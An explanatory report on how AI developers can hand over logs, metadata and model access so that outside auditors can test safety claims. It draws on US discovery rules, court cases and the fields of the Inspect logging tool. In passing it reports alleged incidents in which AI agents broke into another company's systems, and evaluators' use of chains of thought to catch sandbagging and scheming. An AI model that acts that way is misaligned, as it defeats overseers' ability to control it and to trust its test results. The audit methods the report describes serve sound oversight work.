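# Forms of data production that let outside auditors test AI systems without full disclosure

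## What does an auditor test, and what can a developer hand over?

AI developers make claims about how often a model gives dangerous answers, how well its safeguards hold, and whether staff followed company rules before a release. Many of these claims appear in a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model. System cards can give little detail about how the developer reached its results, as NPR reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

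An AI audit is an outsider's check of a developer's statements about its system against evidence, much of which only the developer holds. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) divides this work into verification, which means confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation, which means measuring or analysing the properties of a model or the organisation behind it. A claim under test is a specific statement by a developer about its system that evidence could show to be false. "We thought about safety before deploying this system", the paper's example of a trivial claim, hardly qualifies, because almost any record would be consistent with it.

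Suppose a developer puts 10,000 test prompts to its chat model and reports that the model gave a harmful answer to 40 of them, or 0.4%. An outsider could doubt that figure for several reasons. Someone may have miscounted. The scoring method may have passed harmful answers as harmless. The company may have run the test five times and published the best run. Customers may be using a later version of the model than the one tested. Recounting the scores would catch only the miscount, so what an auditor can conclude depends on what the developer hands over and in what form.

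The developer has reasons not to publish everything. The alternative is production, which means giving a limited set of people records, or access to them, under stated conditions.

### Who the auditors are

Auditors differ mostly in what entitles them to the evidence. A party to a lawsuit can hire an expert, and a court can order the other side to produce material for that expert to examine. California's suit against OpenAI, filed in November 2026, may well lead to such an order. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", including a break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Alleging that many incidents is likely to lead to a dispute over logs.

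Regulators can also demand evidence where a statute gives them the power. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* that the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide probe of AI laboratories. Governments also run bodies that test models before release. Brundage and colleagues credit two of them, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with finding safety problems that developers then fixed.

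A contracted evaluator's access depends on its contract. METR (2026), a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described one such arrangement in its post on OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI let METR query the final model and a "railfree" version through an API, an interface through which outside software sends prompts and receives answers. It also supplied the model's raw chain of thought (the working that a model writes out before its answer) and answers to a questionnaire. METR worked under a standard non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. Contracted evaluators may also have little time. NPR reported that SecureBio, which tests models' biological capabilities, agreed with OpenAI on five business days for the Astra model and got four. According to AEF-1, a standard that several evaluators have voluntarily adopted, an independent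 evaluation often needs 20 business days or more.

An embedded assessor works temporarily inside the developer's offices and systems. Anthropic named its first, Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, in September 2026. Two months later, OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. OpenAI says it will give them access to resources ranging from source code and training data to discussions with its engineers, depending on the evaluation. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, called the scopes "very narrow" and said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees.

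Independent researchers have no agreement with the developer. They can probe a public product without permission, but they risk legal claims that they violated copyright or a contract, or got around a company's terms of service, according to *AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA).

### What a developer can produce

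The material that any of these people might ask for includes:

- outputs, the answers that the model gives to particular prompts;
- run logs, the machine-written records of a model's inputs, outputs, tool calls (its uses of other software) and settings, during a test or in use;
- test sets and scores, meaning the prompts, the rules for marking the answers and the mark that each answer received;
- training data, the text and other material from which the model learned;
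- source code for training, testing and running the model;
- weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds, preferably as a model snapshot, one fixed and identified version that an auditor can tie to a test;
- internal documents such as incident reports, risk assessments, board minutes and the emails in which managers approved a release;
- interviews with the staff who did the work.

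Brundage and colleagues give a longer list, which includes records of computing power, users' complaints and casual conversations with employees. Von Arx supports talking to employees because they can tell outsiders what the outsiders are missing.

The scores and the run log matter most for the 0.4% claim. Training data also matters for checking whether the model had already seen the test prompts.

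Metadata and hashes also help an auditor trust a record. GW Law's *Glossary of Common E-Discovery Terms*, using a definition from the Sedona Conference, a legal institute, defines metadata as data about a file, as opposed to the file's content. For a test log, it would include the time of each answer, the model version and the settings. A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. Changing a single bit of the file produces a completely different fingerprint, according to *Digital Fingerprint*, a glossary entry from NIST, the US standards agency. If a developer gives an auditor the hash of its log on the day of the test and the log itself a year later, the auditor can compute the hash again and compare. A match means that nobody has altered the log since the day of the test, though the log may have been inaccurate from the start.

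### Degrees of access to the model

With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a model and see its outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal values, such as the probability the model assigned to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word). With white-box access, the auditor can inspect the weights and all the activations (the intermediate numbers the model computes), and can train the model further to see what changes. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly this scheme and adds two categories. "De facto white-box" access lets auditors run any analysis on the system but not copy its weights. "Outside-the-box" access covers material surrounding the model, such as code, documentation, training data and the findings of internal tests.

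Other writers define grey-box access differently. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a company that runs somebody else's model and has the serving logs, prompts and tool-call records, but not the weights or training data. Brundage and colleagues use the term for access to chains of thought, raw output values and samples of internal logs. Readers therefore can't know from the term alone what an auditor saw. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, the British defence think tank RUSI recommends a shared set of terms.

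*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that an informative audit needs at least black-box access, and Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous one needs more. Both can be right, so the disagreement over how much access is enough is smaller than it looks.

### Why developers hold back

In the current negotiations, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that embedded evaluators could carry proprietary information to rivals, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Measures under discussion in October 2026 included having laboratory employees watch the evaluators at work and barring an evaluator from working at two laboratories at once. The two sides argue over redactions because what a laboratory regards as crucial intellectual property can also be what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk.

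Sharing weights is riskier, because anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. RUSI lists intellectual property theft, manipulation of the model and its use as a weapon among the threats that secure access must guard against.

Handing over records can also expose personal data. Run logs from a chat product contain users' conversations, and NTIA notes that testing a lending system for discrimination might require personal data about loan applicants. Other material could help people cause harm. A detailed account of how a safeguard works can help someone break it, and developers already withhold details of how they think people might misuse a model to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Brundage and colleagues add that export controls may restrict what foreign nationals can see.

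Some companies have also argued that auditors do not need access to a system's internals. In 2021, while lobbying on the draft EU AI Act, Google claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to source code, and it gave input/output auditing as an example. Casper and colleagues call the claim unsubstantiated.

Concerns about secrecy are legitimate, but they mostly affect how a developer should hand over data and seldom justify refusing to do so. Users' privacy is a reason to mask names in a log, but not to withhold the scores. Fear of theft is a reason to keep the weights on the developer's premises, where an auditor could still test them. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already share sensitive information under controlled terms with financial auditors, potential buyers and hired hackers.

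Auditors also need to keep their test prompts secret, because a developer that learns them can train the model to pass the tests. Brundage and colleagues therefore want test environments that the company cannot monitor.

### Reading again, recomputing and running again

An auditor can check a reported result in three ways: read the record again, recompute the result from the record, or run the model again. Financial auditors have long had names for close equivalents. *AS 1105*, a standard from the PCAOB, the board that oversees audits of US public companies, distinguishes inspection (examining information), recalculation (checking its arithmetic), and reperformance (independently repeating a procedure first carried out by company staff).

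In the invented case, an auditor who reads the answers checks whether the 40 really are harmful and whether some of the other 9,960 are too. This requires only legible text. To recompute the result, the auditor recounts the marks or applies a stricter marking rule to every answer, which requires the original rule and the complete set of items in a form that software can process. To run the model again, the auditor also needs the prompts, the settings, and a connection to the same model snapshot or a working copy of it. The second result will probably not match the first exactly, because chat models usually choose their words partly at random. A rerun might produce 36 or 45 harmful answers even if nothing is wrong. Of the three tests, only rerunning can reveal that an orderly log does not reflect how the model behaves.

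The common forms of production, from least to most testable, allow different tests:

| Form of production | What the auditor gets in the invented case | Strongest test it allows | What the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative summary | A paragraph with the two numbers and a description of the method | Reading the statement | Every underlying record |
| Static rendering | A PDF, TIFF image or printout of prompts, answers and marks | Reading each answer | The working file and, usually, its metadata |
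| Native data with metadata | The log in the format in which the test software wrote it, with times, versions and settings | Recomputing the result | The model and its code |
| Live queries | A connection through which to send the old prompts or new ones | Running the model again | The weights and the training data |
| Supervised inspection | Time with the code, logs and model on machines that the developer controls | Running the model again and examining its internals | Control over what leaves the room |
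| Computed answer or proof | A result, with evidence that a stated program produced it from stated data | Checking that one computation | Everything except the result |

A developer can strengthen a narrative summary by signing it. This makes it a company attestation, a formal written statement that a fact is true, given in place of the underlying evidence. The signature gives the auditor someone to hold responsible but nothing more to test, and the PCAOB does not consider questioning company staff sufficient evidence by itself. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels by how much the auditor has to take on trust. At the lowest level, auditors accept the company's statements largely at face value, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an engagement of several weeks to a few months costs $300,000 to $600,000. At the highest, which they consider infeasible so far, auditors assume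 that the company is actively trying to deceive them.

Static and native forms can look identical on a screen. Under the Sedona definition in GW Law's glossary, a static format keeps the look of a document but does not let the recipient see its metadata or manipulate its information, unless the producing side also preserves agreed metadata and text. The difference matters little for a two-page memo, but it determines whether an auditor can recount 10,000 scored answers by machine.

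The order in the table is only approximate, because a form that allows a stronger test does not always allow the weaker ones. Live queries let an auditor run the model again but don't show the original test, so the auditor cannot tell whether the company dropped awkward prompts before calculating the reported 0.4%. To check that figure, the auditor needs the native log as well as the model.

A computed answer or proof fits the order least well. It comes last because it can settle a single statement without anyone having to trust the developer's computation, but it shows the auditor less than a PDF would. A developer can produce one with a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor that runs code on data the machine's owner cannot read or alter. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, which uses cryptography to show that a computation was correct while revealing nothing else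 about its secret inputs. Either method could show that a counting program found 40 "harmful" marks in a particular file of 10,000, but not whether a person reading the answers would have marked 60.

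## What form of production do the US civil discovery rules require?

In a US federal lawsuit, each side can make the other hand over relevant evidence before trial, a process called discovery. *Rule 34* of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the form in which electronic records are handed over. Only a litigant can invoke it, so it doesn't directly help a contracted evaluator or an embedded assessor. But judges have spent two decades applying it to problems that any auditor of an AI system will face, such as whether a picture of a spreadsheet can adequately replace the spreadsheet, and who pays when the first copy is useless.

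The provisions on form took effect in December 2006, when amendments added "electronically stored information" to Rule 34. The advisory committee that drafted them also wrote a note explaining its intentions, which courts use to interpret the text. *Amendments to Federal Rules Effective December 1, 2025* (2025), a list from the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Michigan, includes Rules 16 and 26 but not Rule 34. Lawyers who want evidence about an AI system therefore still work under the 2006 wording on form.

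### The rule step by step

Under Rule 34(a), a party can send the other side a written request to "inspect, copy, test, or sample" documents and electronic data in the other side's "possession, custody, or control", within Rule 26's limits on relevance and cost. This includes data that the other side must first translate into a usable form. A party can also request physical objects, or entry onto the other side's property to inspect or test something there.

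The requesting party can specify the form in which it wants the data, including different forms for different kinds of record. The responding party normally has 30 days to answer. It can produce the data in that form, or object and state which form it will use instead. If the requesting party still disagrees, the two sides must meet and try to resolve the dispute before either asks a judge to intervene.

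If the request names no form and no agreement or court order specifies one, the responding party can produce the data either in the form in which it ordinarily maintains them or in another "reasonably usable" form. Under the committee's note, however, it may not convert the data into a form that makes them harder for the other side to use efficiently in the case. If the party keeps the data in searchable form, it should not hand them over in a form that "removes or significantly degrades" that feature. For example, a company that can search its emails by keyword can't deliver photographs of printouts.

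Unless the parties agree or a court orders otherwise, a party does not have to produce the same data in more than one form. A requester who accepts PDFs will therefore struggle to get the same data as a database later.

The committee also addressed what "test" means for a computer system. It wrote that it did not intend to create a routine right of direct access to the other party's systems, although some circumstances might justify it, and it told courts to guard against undue intrusion. A party that wants direct access has to explain why copies are not enough.

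In the invented case of the 0.4% claim, a plaintiff's expert who wants to recount the marks should ask for the native log with its metadata. If she asks only for "all documents about the test", the developer might send a searchable PDF and call it reasonably usable. She could object that a PDF hinders the recount, but she would have to persuade a judge of that. If she had asked for the native log, she could have pointed to her request instead.

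### Images with a load file

Litigants usually compromise by having the producing party convert each email or memo into page images, typically TIFF files, and send them with a load file. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania, in one order, defined a load file as an electronic file for importing a production into a document database. It loads the images, the text, the available metadata, and a record of where each document begins and which attachments belong to which email. The recipient can then search the text and sort the documents by date or sender, even though each page is only an image.

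Parties commonly exempt spreadsheets from conversion to static images. The Sedona Conference's *Specifications for Production* (2025) describes a hybrid as the most common arrangement today. In its standard example, parties produce spreadsheets in native format, and emails and word-processing files in native format with a static image alongside. Brown (2014), a lawyer writing for the e-discovery group EDRM, had already made an exception for files such as Excel because they "are not usable in image format". An image of a spreadsheet shows the number in a cell but not the formula that produced it. Images work even less well for databases, because their tables mean little without the metadata that records how they relate to each other.

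Parties have good reasons to produce ordinary documents as images. A lawyer can black out a privileged sentence or a Social Security number on an image, while many native files are hard to redact. Each page can carry a confidentiality stamp and a Bates number, a unique serial number that lets witnesses, judges and lawyers turn to the same page. The recipient can read an image without the program that made the file. An image also doesn't carry hidden text that the producing party had deleted or never noticed. It looks the same each time someone opens it, which makes it a good exhibit.

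Most of these advantages don't require images of everything. The Sedona Conference notes that a native file can have its own identifying number, which a party adds to an image of the file when using it at a hearing. An expert could redo the counts from the native test log and then print the twelve conversations she wants a jury to read. Redaction is harder to do without images, and The Sedona Conference's sample terms let parties use TIFF or PDF for documents that no native redaction tool can handle. Images can also cost more, since converting the files takes processing time that a native production largely avoids.

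Habit also helps keep the format in use. In *Everything's New Except Production Formats*, published by ACEDS, an association of e-discovery specialists, a practitioner complains that some review platforms still can't accept colour TIFF files.

### Scrubbed spreadsheets in *Williams v. Sprint*

In *Williams v. Sprint/United Management Company* (2005), in the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas, former employees claimed that Sprint had chosen them for layoffs because of their age. About 1,700 plaintiffs remained in the case. As the parties had first agreed, Sprint had been sending TIFF images of the spreadsheets it used to choose whom to lay off. The plaintiffs then asked for the working Excel files so they could run statistics without retyping all the data. Their lawyer told the court that the images left out some columns and cut off entries mid-sentence.

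Sprint delivered 3,083 spreadsheets in June 2005, with 983 more to follow. It had first used software to delete ("scrub") the metadata and had locked cells so that the plaintiffs could not access their contents. Sprint argued that the metadata were irrelevant, that the plaintiffs had never asked for them, and that they might let someone recover privileged material deleted from the files. It said it had locked the cells to protect the integrity of the data.

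Magistrate Judge David Waxse objected to Sprint removing the metadata without telling anyone. He accepted its removal of Social Security numbers and privileged legal analyses, because Sprint had told the court about it in advance and the plaintiffs had not objected. He held that a party ordered to produce files as it ordinarily keeps them must leave the metadata intact unless it objects in time, gets the other side's agreement or asks for a protective order. He put the burden of objecting on the producing party because it already has the metadata and can judge whether they are sensitive. The law-firm summary *Order to Produce Electronic Spreadsheets as Kept in the Ordinary Course* (2005) reports that the cells also had to stay unlocked.

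The judge agreed that some of the metadata might be irrelevant. But the plaintiffs alleged that Sprint had reworked its pools of employees until the results passed a test for discrimination, so he wanted the plaintiffs to see who had changed the spreadsheets and when, and which versions were drafts. If an AI developer ran a test five times and published the best run, any files it kept would contain similar traces.

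Sprint's worry about integrity was reasonable, but locking the cells was a poor way to address it. Sprint could instead have recorded a hash of each file and let the plaintiffs work freely on their copies.

The plaintiffs in *Williams* later sought sanctions against Sprint over missing, late and non-native spreadsheets, but the judge refused, according to *Magistrate Judge Explains Why Discovery Sanctions Against Defendant Were Not Warranted* (2007).

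### Kinds of metadata in *Aguilar v. ICE*

More than thirty Latino plaintiffs sued the US immigration agency ICE over searches of their homes, and asked for metadata on nearly everything. Magistrate Judge Frank Maas, who remarked that metadata had become "the new black", sorted the requests by type of record. Maas (2008), in *Aguilar v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement Division*, distinguished three kinds of metadata:

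- substantive metadata, which an application stores inside a document, such as earlier edits and comments;
- system metadata, which the user or the organisation's computers record about a file, such as its author and the dates of its creation and last change;
- embedded metadata, which a user puts into a file but a reader doesn't normally see, such as spreadsheet formulas, hidden columns and links.

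He cited a protocol from the federal court in Maryland, under which parties should routinely produce embedded metadata but not necessarily substantive metadata. Other courts had commented that most system metadata have no value as evidence, though they matter if someone disputes a document's authenticity or needs to establish who knew what and when.

An AI run log doesn't fit neatly into these categories. One developer might record the model version and the temperature, which controls how random the model's word choices are, as ordinary columns in the log, while another might keep them in a separate configuration file. *Williams* offers a more practical test: the more interactive the application, the more its metadata matter to understanding its output. Judge Waxse put word processing at the low end of this scale, spreadsheets in the middle and databases at the high end. A scored test log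 probably belongs near the database end, because a score means little unless the auditor can connect it to the right prompt, answer and model version.

Judge Maas's orders varied with the cost and likely use of each kind of record. If emails had reached ICE's legal office with their metadata intact, ICE had to produce them again with that metadata. He did not make the agency collect emails again if officials had altered the metadata by forwarding them to the office. He ordered the spreadsheets in native form, largely because ICE was willing, although he thought they were simple lists whose formulas added little. The plaintiffs could have the metadata for Word and PowerPoint files if they paid for the second production. The form of production can therefore depend partly on whether the requester can pay for it.

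### What federal agencies ask for

Federal agencies also demand records under their own investigative powers, and they publish detailed instructions on the form of production. The *Data Delivery Standards* (2026) apply to records that companies send to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The FTC's competition bureau issued the *Production Guide* (2023), but instructions in a particular request take precedence over it.

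| Record | SEC | FTC |
|---|---|---|
| Email | Images, searchable text and metadata, with copies of the original files | TIFF images with extracted text may be enough |
| Spreadsheets | Native, with a numbered placeholder image | Native |
| Databases and unusual data | Discuss the format with staff first | Discuss first; access to a cloud database can replace production |
| Software | Staff will explore other formats if a file needs uncommon proprietary software | Programs on separate, labelled media, so that staff can isolate and inspect them |

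The SEC is stricter about originals and won't treat a PDF as a native file unless the document began as a PDF. The FTC addresses live systems more explicitly. The *Electronic Production Letter Attachment 1*, which the Justice Department's antitrust division uses, tells companies to talk to staff before producing any database. It allows direct access to a company's intranet over a secure connection but warns of "significant technical challenges".

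Unusually, the SEC prefers accounting firms to produce their audit workpapers twice, once with page numbers and once in native form through a laptop or web platform, so that its staff see them in the arrangement the audit team used. The firm and the agency first agree in writing on access and the use of the software. This approach would suit an AI developer's test records well, because an investigator could follow a result from the prompt to the score in the developer's own tool.

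### Proportionality and trade secrets

Rule 26(b) limits discovery to material that is relevant and proportional to the needs of the case. Judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, the parties' resources and access to the information, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. Under principles posted on GW Law's website, parties should apply the same proportionality standard to every phase of electronic discovery, including production. A party can also hold back data from sources that it identifies as "not reasonably accessible" because of cost, unless a judge finds good cause to order its production. On that basis, Judge Maas excused ICE from restoring its email back-up tapes, because the work would be expensive and nobody had shown that it was likely to turn up anything important.

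For the 10,000-prompt claim, proportionality tends to favour producing the native log. The developer already has the file, the plaintiff can't get the information elsewhere, and copying the file costs less than turning it into images. A request to run the model is harder to justify because running it takes computing power, staff time and security precautions. The request's success would depend on whether the plaintiff could already answer the question from the log.

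Under Rule 26(c), a court can issue a protective order for good cause, and the rule specifically covers trade secrets and confidential research and commercial information. The judge can forbid disclosure or restrict it, for instance to named experts who may use the material only for the lawsuit. Trade secrecy isn't an absolute defence to discovery in US federal courts, so a developer that says its log is commercially valuable will usually be arguing about the terms on which experts see it.

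A developer may still worry that someone will violate the protective order, especially if it covers model weights. Courts have responded with special procedures for source code and, more recently, for AI systems. But when the only concern is keeping a test log confidential, a protective order is a better solution than producing the log as a PDF, which can also leak and is less useful to the expert.

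### How well do the rules fit an AI model?

Rule 34 works best for records that already exist when a party requests them. *Protocol for Document Collection Production* (2023), a federal court order, defines native files to include those that an "artificial intelligence-based application" creates. The order therefore covers a chatbot's stored conversations but barely addresses access to the chatbot itself.

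A model's weights are stored data, so the rule probably covers them. But an expert would learn almost nothing from reading billions of numbers, so she needs to run the model. The word "test" in the rule helps her, as does an old provision for data that need translating. The committee commented on that provision in 1970, when computer records were usually stored on someone else's mainframe. According to *Williams*, it wrote that if only the responding party's devices could make data usable, a court could require that party to use them to do so.

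The committee's warning about direct access and the general principle that discovery doesn't oblige a party to create new records both count against the expert. I expect that principle to matter less if she types the prompts herself than if she asks the developer to rerun 10,000 prompts and write up the results.

In *Aguilar*, the plaintiffs wanted to know how TECS, a law-enforcement database, was built, and the government refused to tell them, citing law-enforcement privilege. At Judge Maas's suggestion, the government agreed instead to give a live demonstration of a training copy filled with dummy data. Maas gave the plaintiffs ten days after the demonstration to explain in a letter what else they needed. A similar arrangement might work better for an AI model than it did for TECS, because a model answers prompts in the same way without its users' conversations, while dummy data hide a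 database's real contents.

The copy must be the right version, though. ICE's lawyers said they might be able to query TECS as it stood the day before the lawsuit, to allay fears that someone had altered the data since. A developer can do the equivalent only if it still has the model snapshot and its settings.

The rule does not cover logs that a developer never kept. Another of ICE's databases, DACS, could show what had changed in a record and when, but not who had changed it. ICE had since added that feature, but it did not cover the period in dispute. Rule 37(e) allows courts to act against a party that loses electronic data it should have preserved for litigation, but it does not help if the software never recorded the data. Unlike a litigant, an auditor who negotiates a contract before the test can insist on the logging.

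Requesters who do not ask for metadata at the start usually fail to get them. The *Aguilar* plaintiffs sent their first request in February 2008 but did not formally ask for metadata until May, when ICE had almost finished collecting its documents. Judge Maas found that courts in earlier cases had generally ordered metadata if the first request asked for them and the other side had not yet produced the documents, and had tended to refuse later requests. In *Autotech*, the court told the requesting party that it was "the master of its production requests" and had to be satisfied with what it had asked for. The *Williams* court ordered metadata even though the plaintiffs had not initially requested them, because Sprint should have known that they were relevant. The Sedona Conference still warns that a party with a usable but inconvenient production has "little recourse for a do-over".

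This is a bigger problem for someone investigating an AI system than for someone requesting emails. People know that an email has a sender and a date, but an outsider may not know that a developer's test software records a random seed, a retry count or the version of the program that scored the answers, and she can't ask for a field she has never heard of. The SEC addresses this for trading and phone records by requiring companies to describe the structure of the fields and explain any special codes. A litigant can ask for the same description of a run log at the early planning conference required by Rule 26(f), before settling on a form of production.

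## What does an auditor lose when native records are turned into static pages?

An outsider who has never seen a developer's test software can look up what one current tool records. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) makes Inspect, an open-source program for testing language models, and publishes a description of the fields in Inspect's logs. A developer may use other software, but its logs need much the same fields.

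Inspect writes each log as JSON, a text format that stores values in named fields. UK AISI's *Log Files* describes a plain-text .json file and a .eval file, which is now the default. The .eval file is typically an eighth of the size, and software can open one conversation in it without loading the others. One command converts between the two formats, and another prints the schema, which lists the fields and the kind of value each holds.

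If a test is run with Inspect's default settings, only the .eval file would count as native under the definition in a stipulated order on the Justice Department's website. An auditor would lose little by accepting .json instead, because Inspect's tools read both formats.

A PDF loses far more. The easiest way to make one is to print what Inspect's viewer displays, and a printout keeps only the panels that someone opened. UK AISI's *Log Viewer* shows a main screen with a summary of the results and a list of samples, each consisting of one test prompt and the model's attempt at it. A user opens each sample to see the messages, scoring decisions and other data.

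Images with a load file keep more information than images alone, but only in the fields someone chose to include. For scanned documents, the FTC's *Preparing Scanned Documents* recommends the Bates numbers, the page count and the custodian (the person whose files held the document), none of which helps with a model test. The FTC's *Preparing Native Files* asks for Excel, PowerPoint, Access and multimedia files in native format and everything else as images with extracted text and metadata. A company that followed this guidance literally would send a JSON log as images, although the FTC's general guide tells companies to discuss databases with staff first. In a lawsuit, Rule 34 lets the requester ask for the native file instead.

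### The fields of one log

The table assumes the developer produces either a PDF of the prompts, answers and marks, or page images of the same material with an ordinary load file.

| Field | Test it permits | PDF | Images with a load file | Native log |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model snapshot | Checking that customers use the version tested | Only if someone printed the settings | Only if the parties add a field | The model's name, and any substitute that answered |
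| System prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Rerunning the test under the same instructions | Only in full transcripts | Searchable, but only in full transcripts | Yes |
| Sampling settings | Rerunning the test under the same conditions | Rarely | Only if the parties add fields | Yes, with changes made during the run |
| Tool calls | Checking the model's actions as well as its answer | Only in full transcripts | Searchable, but only in full transcripts | Yes, though the tool may shorten long results |
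| Timestamps | Putting runs in order | Rarely | Usually the file's dates only | Yes, for each sample and model call |
| Retries | Comparing retried prompts with the rest | No | No | Yes, with the original errors |
| Errors | Recounting how many prompts the result covers | Usually not | Usually not | Yes |
| Scorer version | Marking the answers again with the same program | No | Only if the parties add a field | Indirectly, through software versions |
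| Token probabilities | Measuring how close the model came to a different answer | No | No | Only if the tester requested them and the model supplies them |

The model field in Inspect's native records holds a name, which does not always identify a specific snapshot of the model. UK AISI's *Reasoning* mentions "rolling aliases" such as gemini-flash-latest, which can refer to different versions over time. An auditor who needs to tie a result to one snapshot should also ask for the exact version or a hash of the weights.

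A model other than the one being tested may also have answered some of the prompts. According to UK AISI's *inspect_ai.model*, a tester using Anthropic's own API can name fallback models to try when Anthropic's safety classifiers refuse a request. Inspect records each substitution, but a PDF with one model's name at the top would make all the answers appear to come from that model. This could matter a great deal in a test for harmful answers, because the most dangerous prompts are the most likely to go to a fallback model.

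Sampling settings are less informative than they used to be. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol reject requests that set a temperature or ask for token probabilities, so Inspect drops those options and issues a warning. Testers of these models choose a level of reasoning effort instead. If they leave it blank, the provider applies its default, which is medium for Astra and high for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. An auditor therefore has to know the provider's default on the day of the test to interpret a blank field.

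Token probabilities, where they exist, can save an auditor many reruns. If a test requires a one-word answer and the log gives "no" a probability of 51% and "yes" 49%, the auditor can see that the model nearly answered "yes". The printed word "no" looks the same whether its probability was 51% or 99.9%.

Inspect has no single field for the scorer's version. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* lists the scorers and their settings, the versions of the software packages, the commit (an identifier for one saved state of the source code), and a flag for uncommitted changes. If the flag is on, the code that ran may differ from the saved code, and the auditor has to ask for the changes. Package versions matter because small fixes can affect how a tool reads its own data. For example, Inspect used to read truncated logs as empty and now reports them as errors, according to UK AISI's release notes.

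Even a native log omits some data. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.event* lists the name, arguments, result and errors of every tool call, and how many bytes Inspect cut from a long result. But Inspect keeps only 100 lines of output from commands run in its sandbox, the isolated environment where a model can run code. By default, it also stores the raw request and response for only the first few calls to each model, plus any that failed. A developer can turn on full recording before the test, but nobody can recover the missing requests and responses afterwards.

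### Recounting the 0.4%

Suppose the developer in the invented case produces a PDF of all 10,000 prompts with the answer and the mark for each. The auditor rereads a random 1,000 of the 9,960 answers marked safe and judges that 6 are harmful. That implies about 60 harmful answers (9,960 × 6/1,000) among all those marked safe. The estimate is imprecise because the sample contained only six harmful answers, and its 95% interval (exact binomial method) runs from 22 to 130.

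Adding the 40 the developer had already counted gives about 100 harmful answers in 10,000, a corrected rate of 1.0% with an interval from 0.6% to 1.7%. Static pages are therefore enough to show that the developer's 0.4% is too low, at least by the auditor's standard of what counts as harmful.

Now suppose the developer produces the native log. Its header lists 10,400 samples, of which only 10,000 were completed. The other 400 ended in errors, perhaps because the scoring program crashed on very long answers, and the developer left them out of its result. The log still contains the answers, so the auditor reads all 400 and finds 30 harmful ones. The estimate becomes 40 + 60 + 30 = 130 harmful answers in 10,400, or 1.25%, with an interval from 0.9% to 1.9%.

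If the errors had occurred at random, the auditor would have expected about 4 harmful answers among the 400. Finding 30 suggests that whatever caused the errors affected harmful answers more often than others. A crash on long answers could explain this, since detailed instructions for something dangerous tend to be long.

Rereading the PDF accounted for twice as many of the missing harmful answers as the error records did, so a static production is still useful. But an auditor who reread all 9,960 printed answers, leaving no sampling uncertainty, would still have missed the other 30.

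The developer need not have hidden anything. An example in UK AISI's *Scoring Policy* has four samples: a correct answer, a wrong answer, a scoring error, and a sample whose grader (a second model that marks the answers) returned a verdict Inspect couldn't read. Inspect reports an accuracy of 0.5, because it divides one correct answer by the two samples with scores. By default, Inspect aborts a run at the first error, so 400 errors mean that someone changed that setting. UK AISI's *Handling Errors* gives an example that tolerates errors in up to 10% of samples. Under that setting, the developer's run would count as successful, because fewer than 4% of its samples failed.

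Retries are harder to spot in static pages. If the developer had rerun the 400 failed prompts until each got a score, the total and completed counts would match, and the original failures would appear only in a list attached to each retried sample. UK AISI warns that retries can distort results because prompts that trigger a bug get extra chances. It recommends checking whether retried samples score differently from the rest.

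Static pages can also hide refusals. Inspect labels refusals and other non-answers separately from wrong answers, but scores both as zero by default. This does little harm in a test of whether a model gives dangerous advice, where refusing is the desired result. In a test of dangerous knowledge, however, a model that refuses every question gets the same zero as one that knows nothing. Inspect's log can record a reason such as "refusal" beside the score, but a PDF that shows only the zeros doesn't distinguish refusal from ignorance.

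A native log can also show changes made after the test. When someone corrects a score with Inspect's editing function, the log keeps the original value, the editor's name and the reason. A PDF made later is likely to show only the final score. The log therefore helps an auditor review an honest developer's corrections, but a dishonest developer could alter the file by other means.

Neither the PDF nor the native log shows how the model answers a new prompt. Inspect can export the settings of a finished run and use them to repeat the test, but repeating it requires access to the model. Retrying a failed run is also risky when the log comes from a company the auditor distrusts, because Inspect's retry command executes code named in the log. UK AISI advises users to retry only logs they trust.

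### Raw and summarised reasoning

Developers often show users only a summary of a model's chain of thought, or nothing at all. As with a PDF, an auditor can read the summary but can't get back to the material behind it.

Inspect's log has separate fields for the raw reasoning, a summary, and a flag that the provider has redacted the text, so the auditor can at least see what kind of material she has. Some providers also report how many tokens the model used for reasoning, which helps her interpret an empty field. It can mean either that the provider withheld the reasoning or that there was none. GPT-5.6 models, for instance, may do no reasoning on a prompt they treat as easy. If the log has a count of 5,000 tokens and a three-sentence summary, the auditor can tell how much reasoning is missing, but not what it contained.

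Outside testers have received different amounts of the models' reasoning. Someone who tests OpenAI's models through the ordinary API can request a summary of it, though some accounts need verification first. Several contracted evaluators got direct access to the chain of thought in tests of GPT-5, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). OpenAI wrote that this access let them identify sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on a test) or scheming that might have been impossible to notice otherwise. METR and Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, have since used reasoning traces in OpenAI evaluations, according to OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026).

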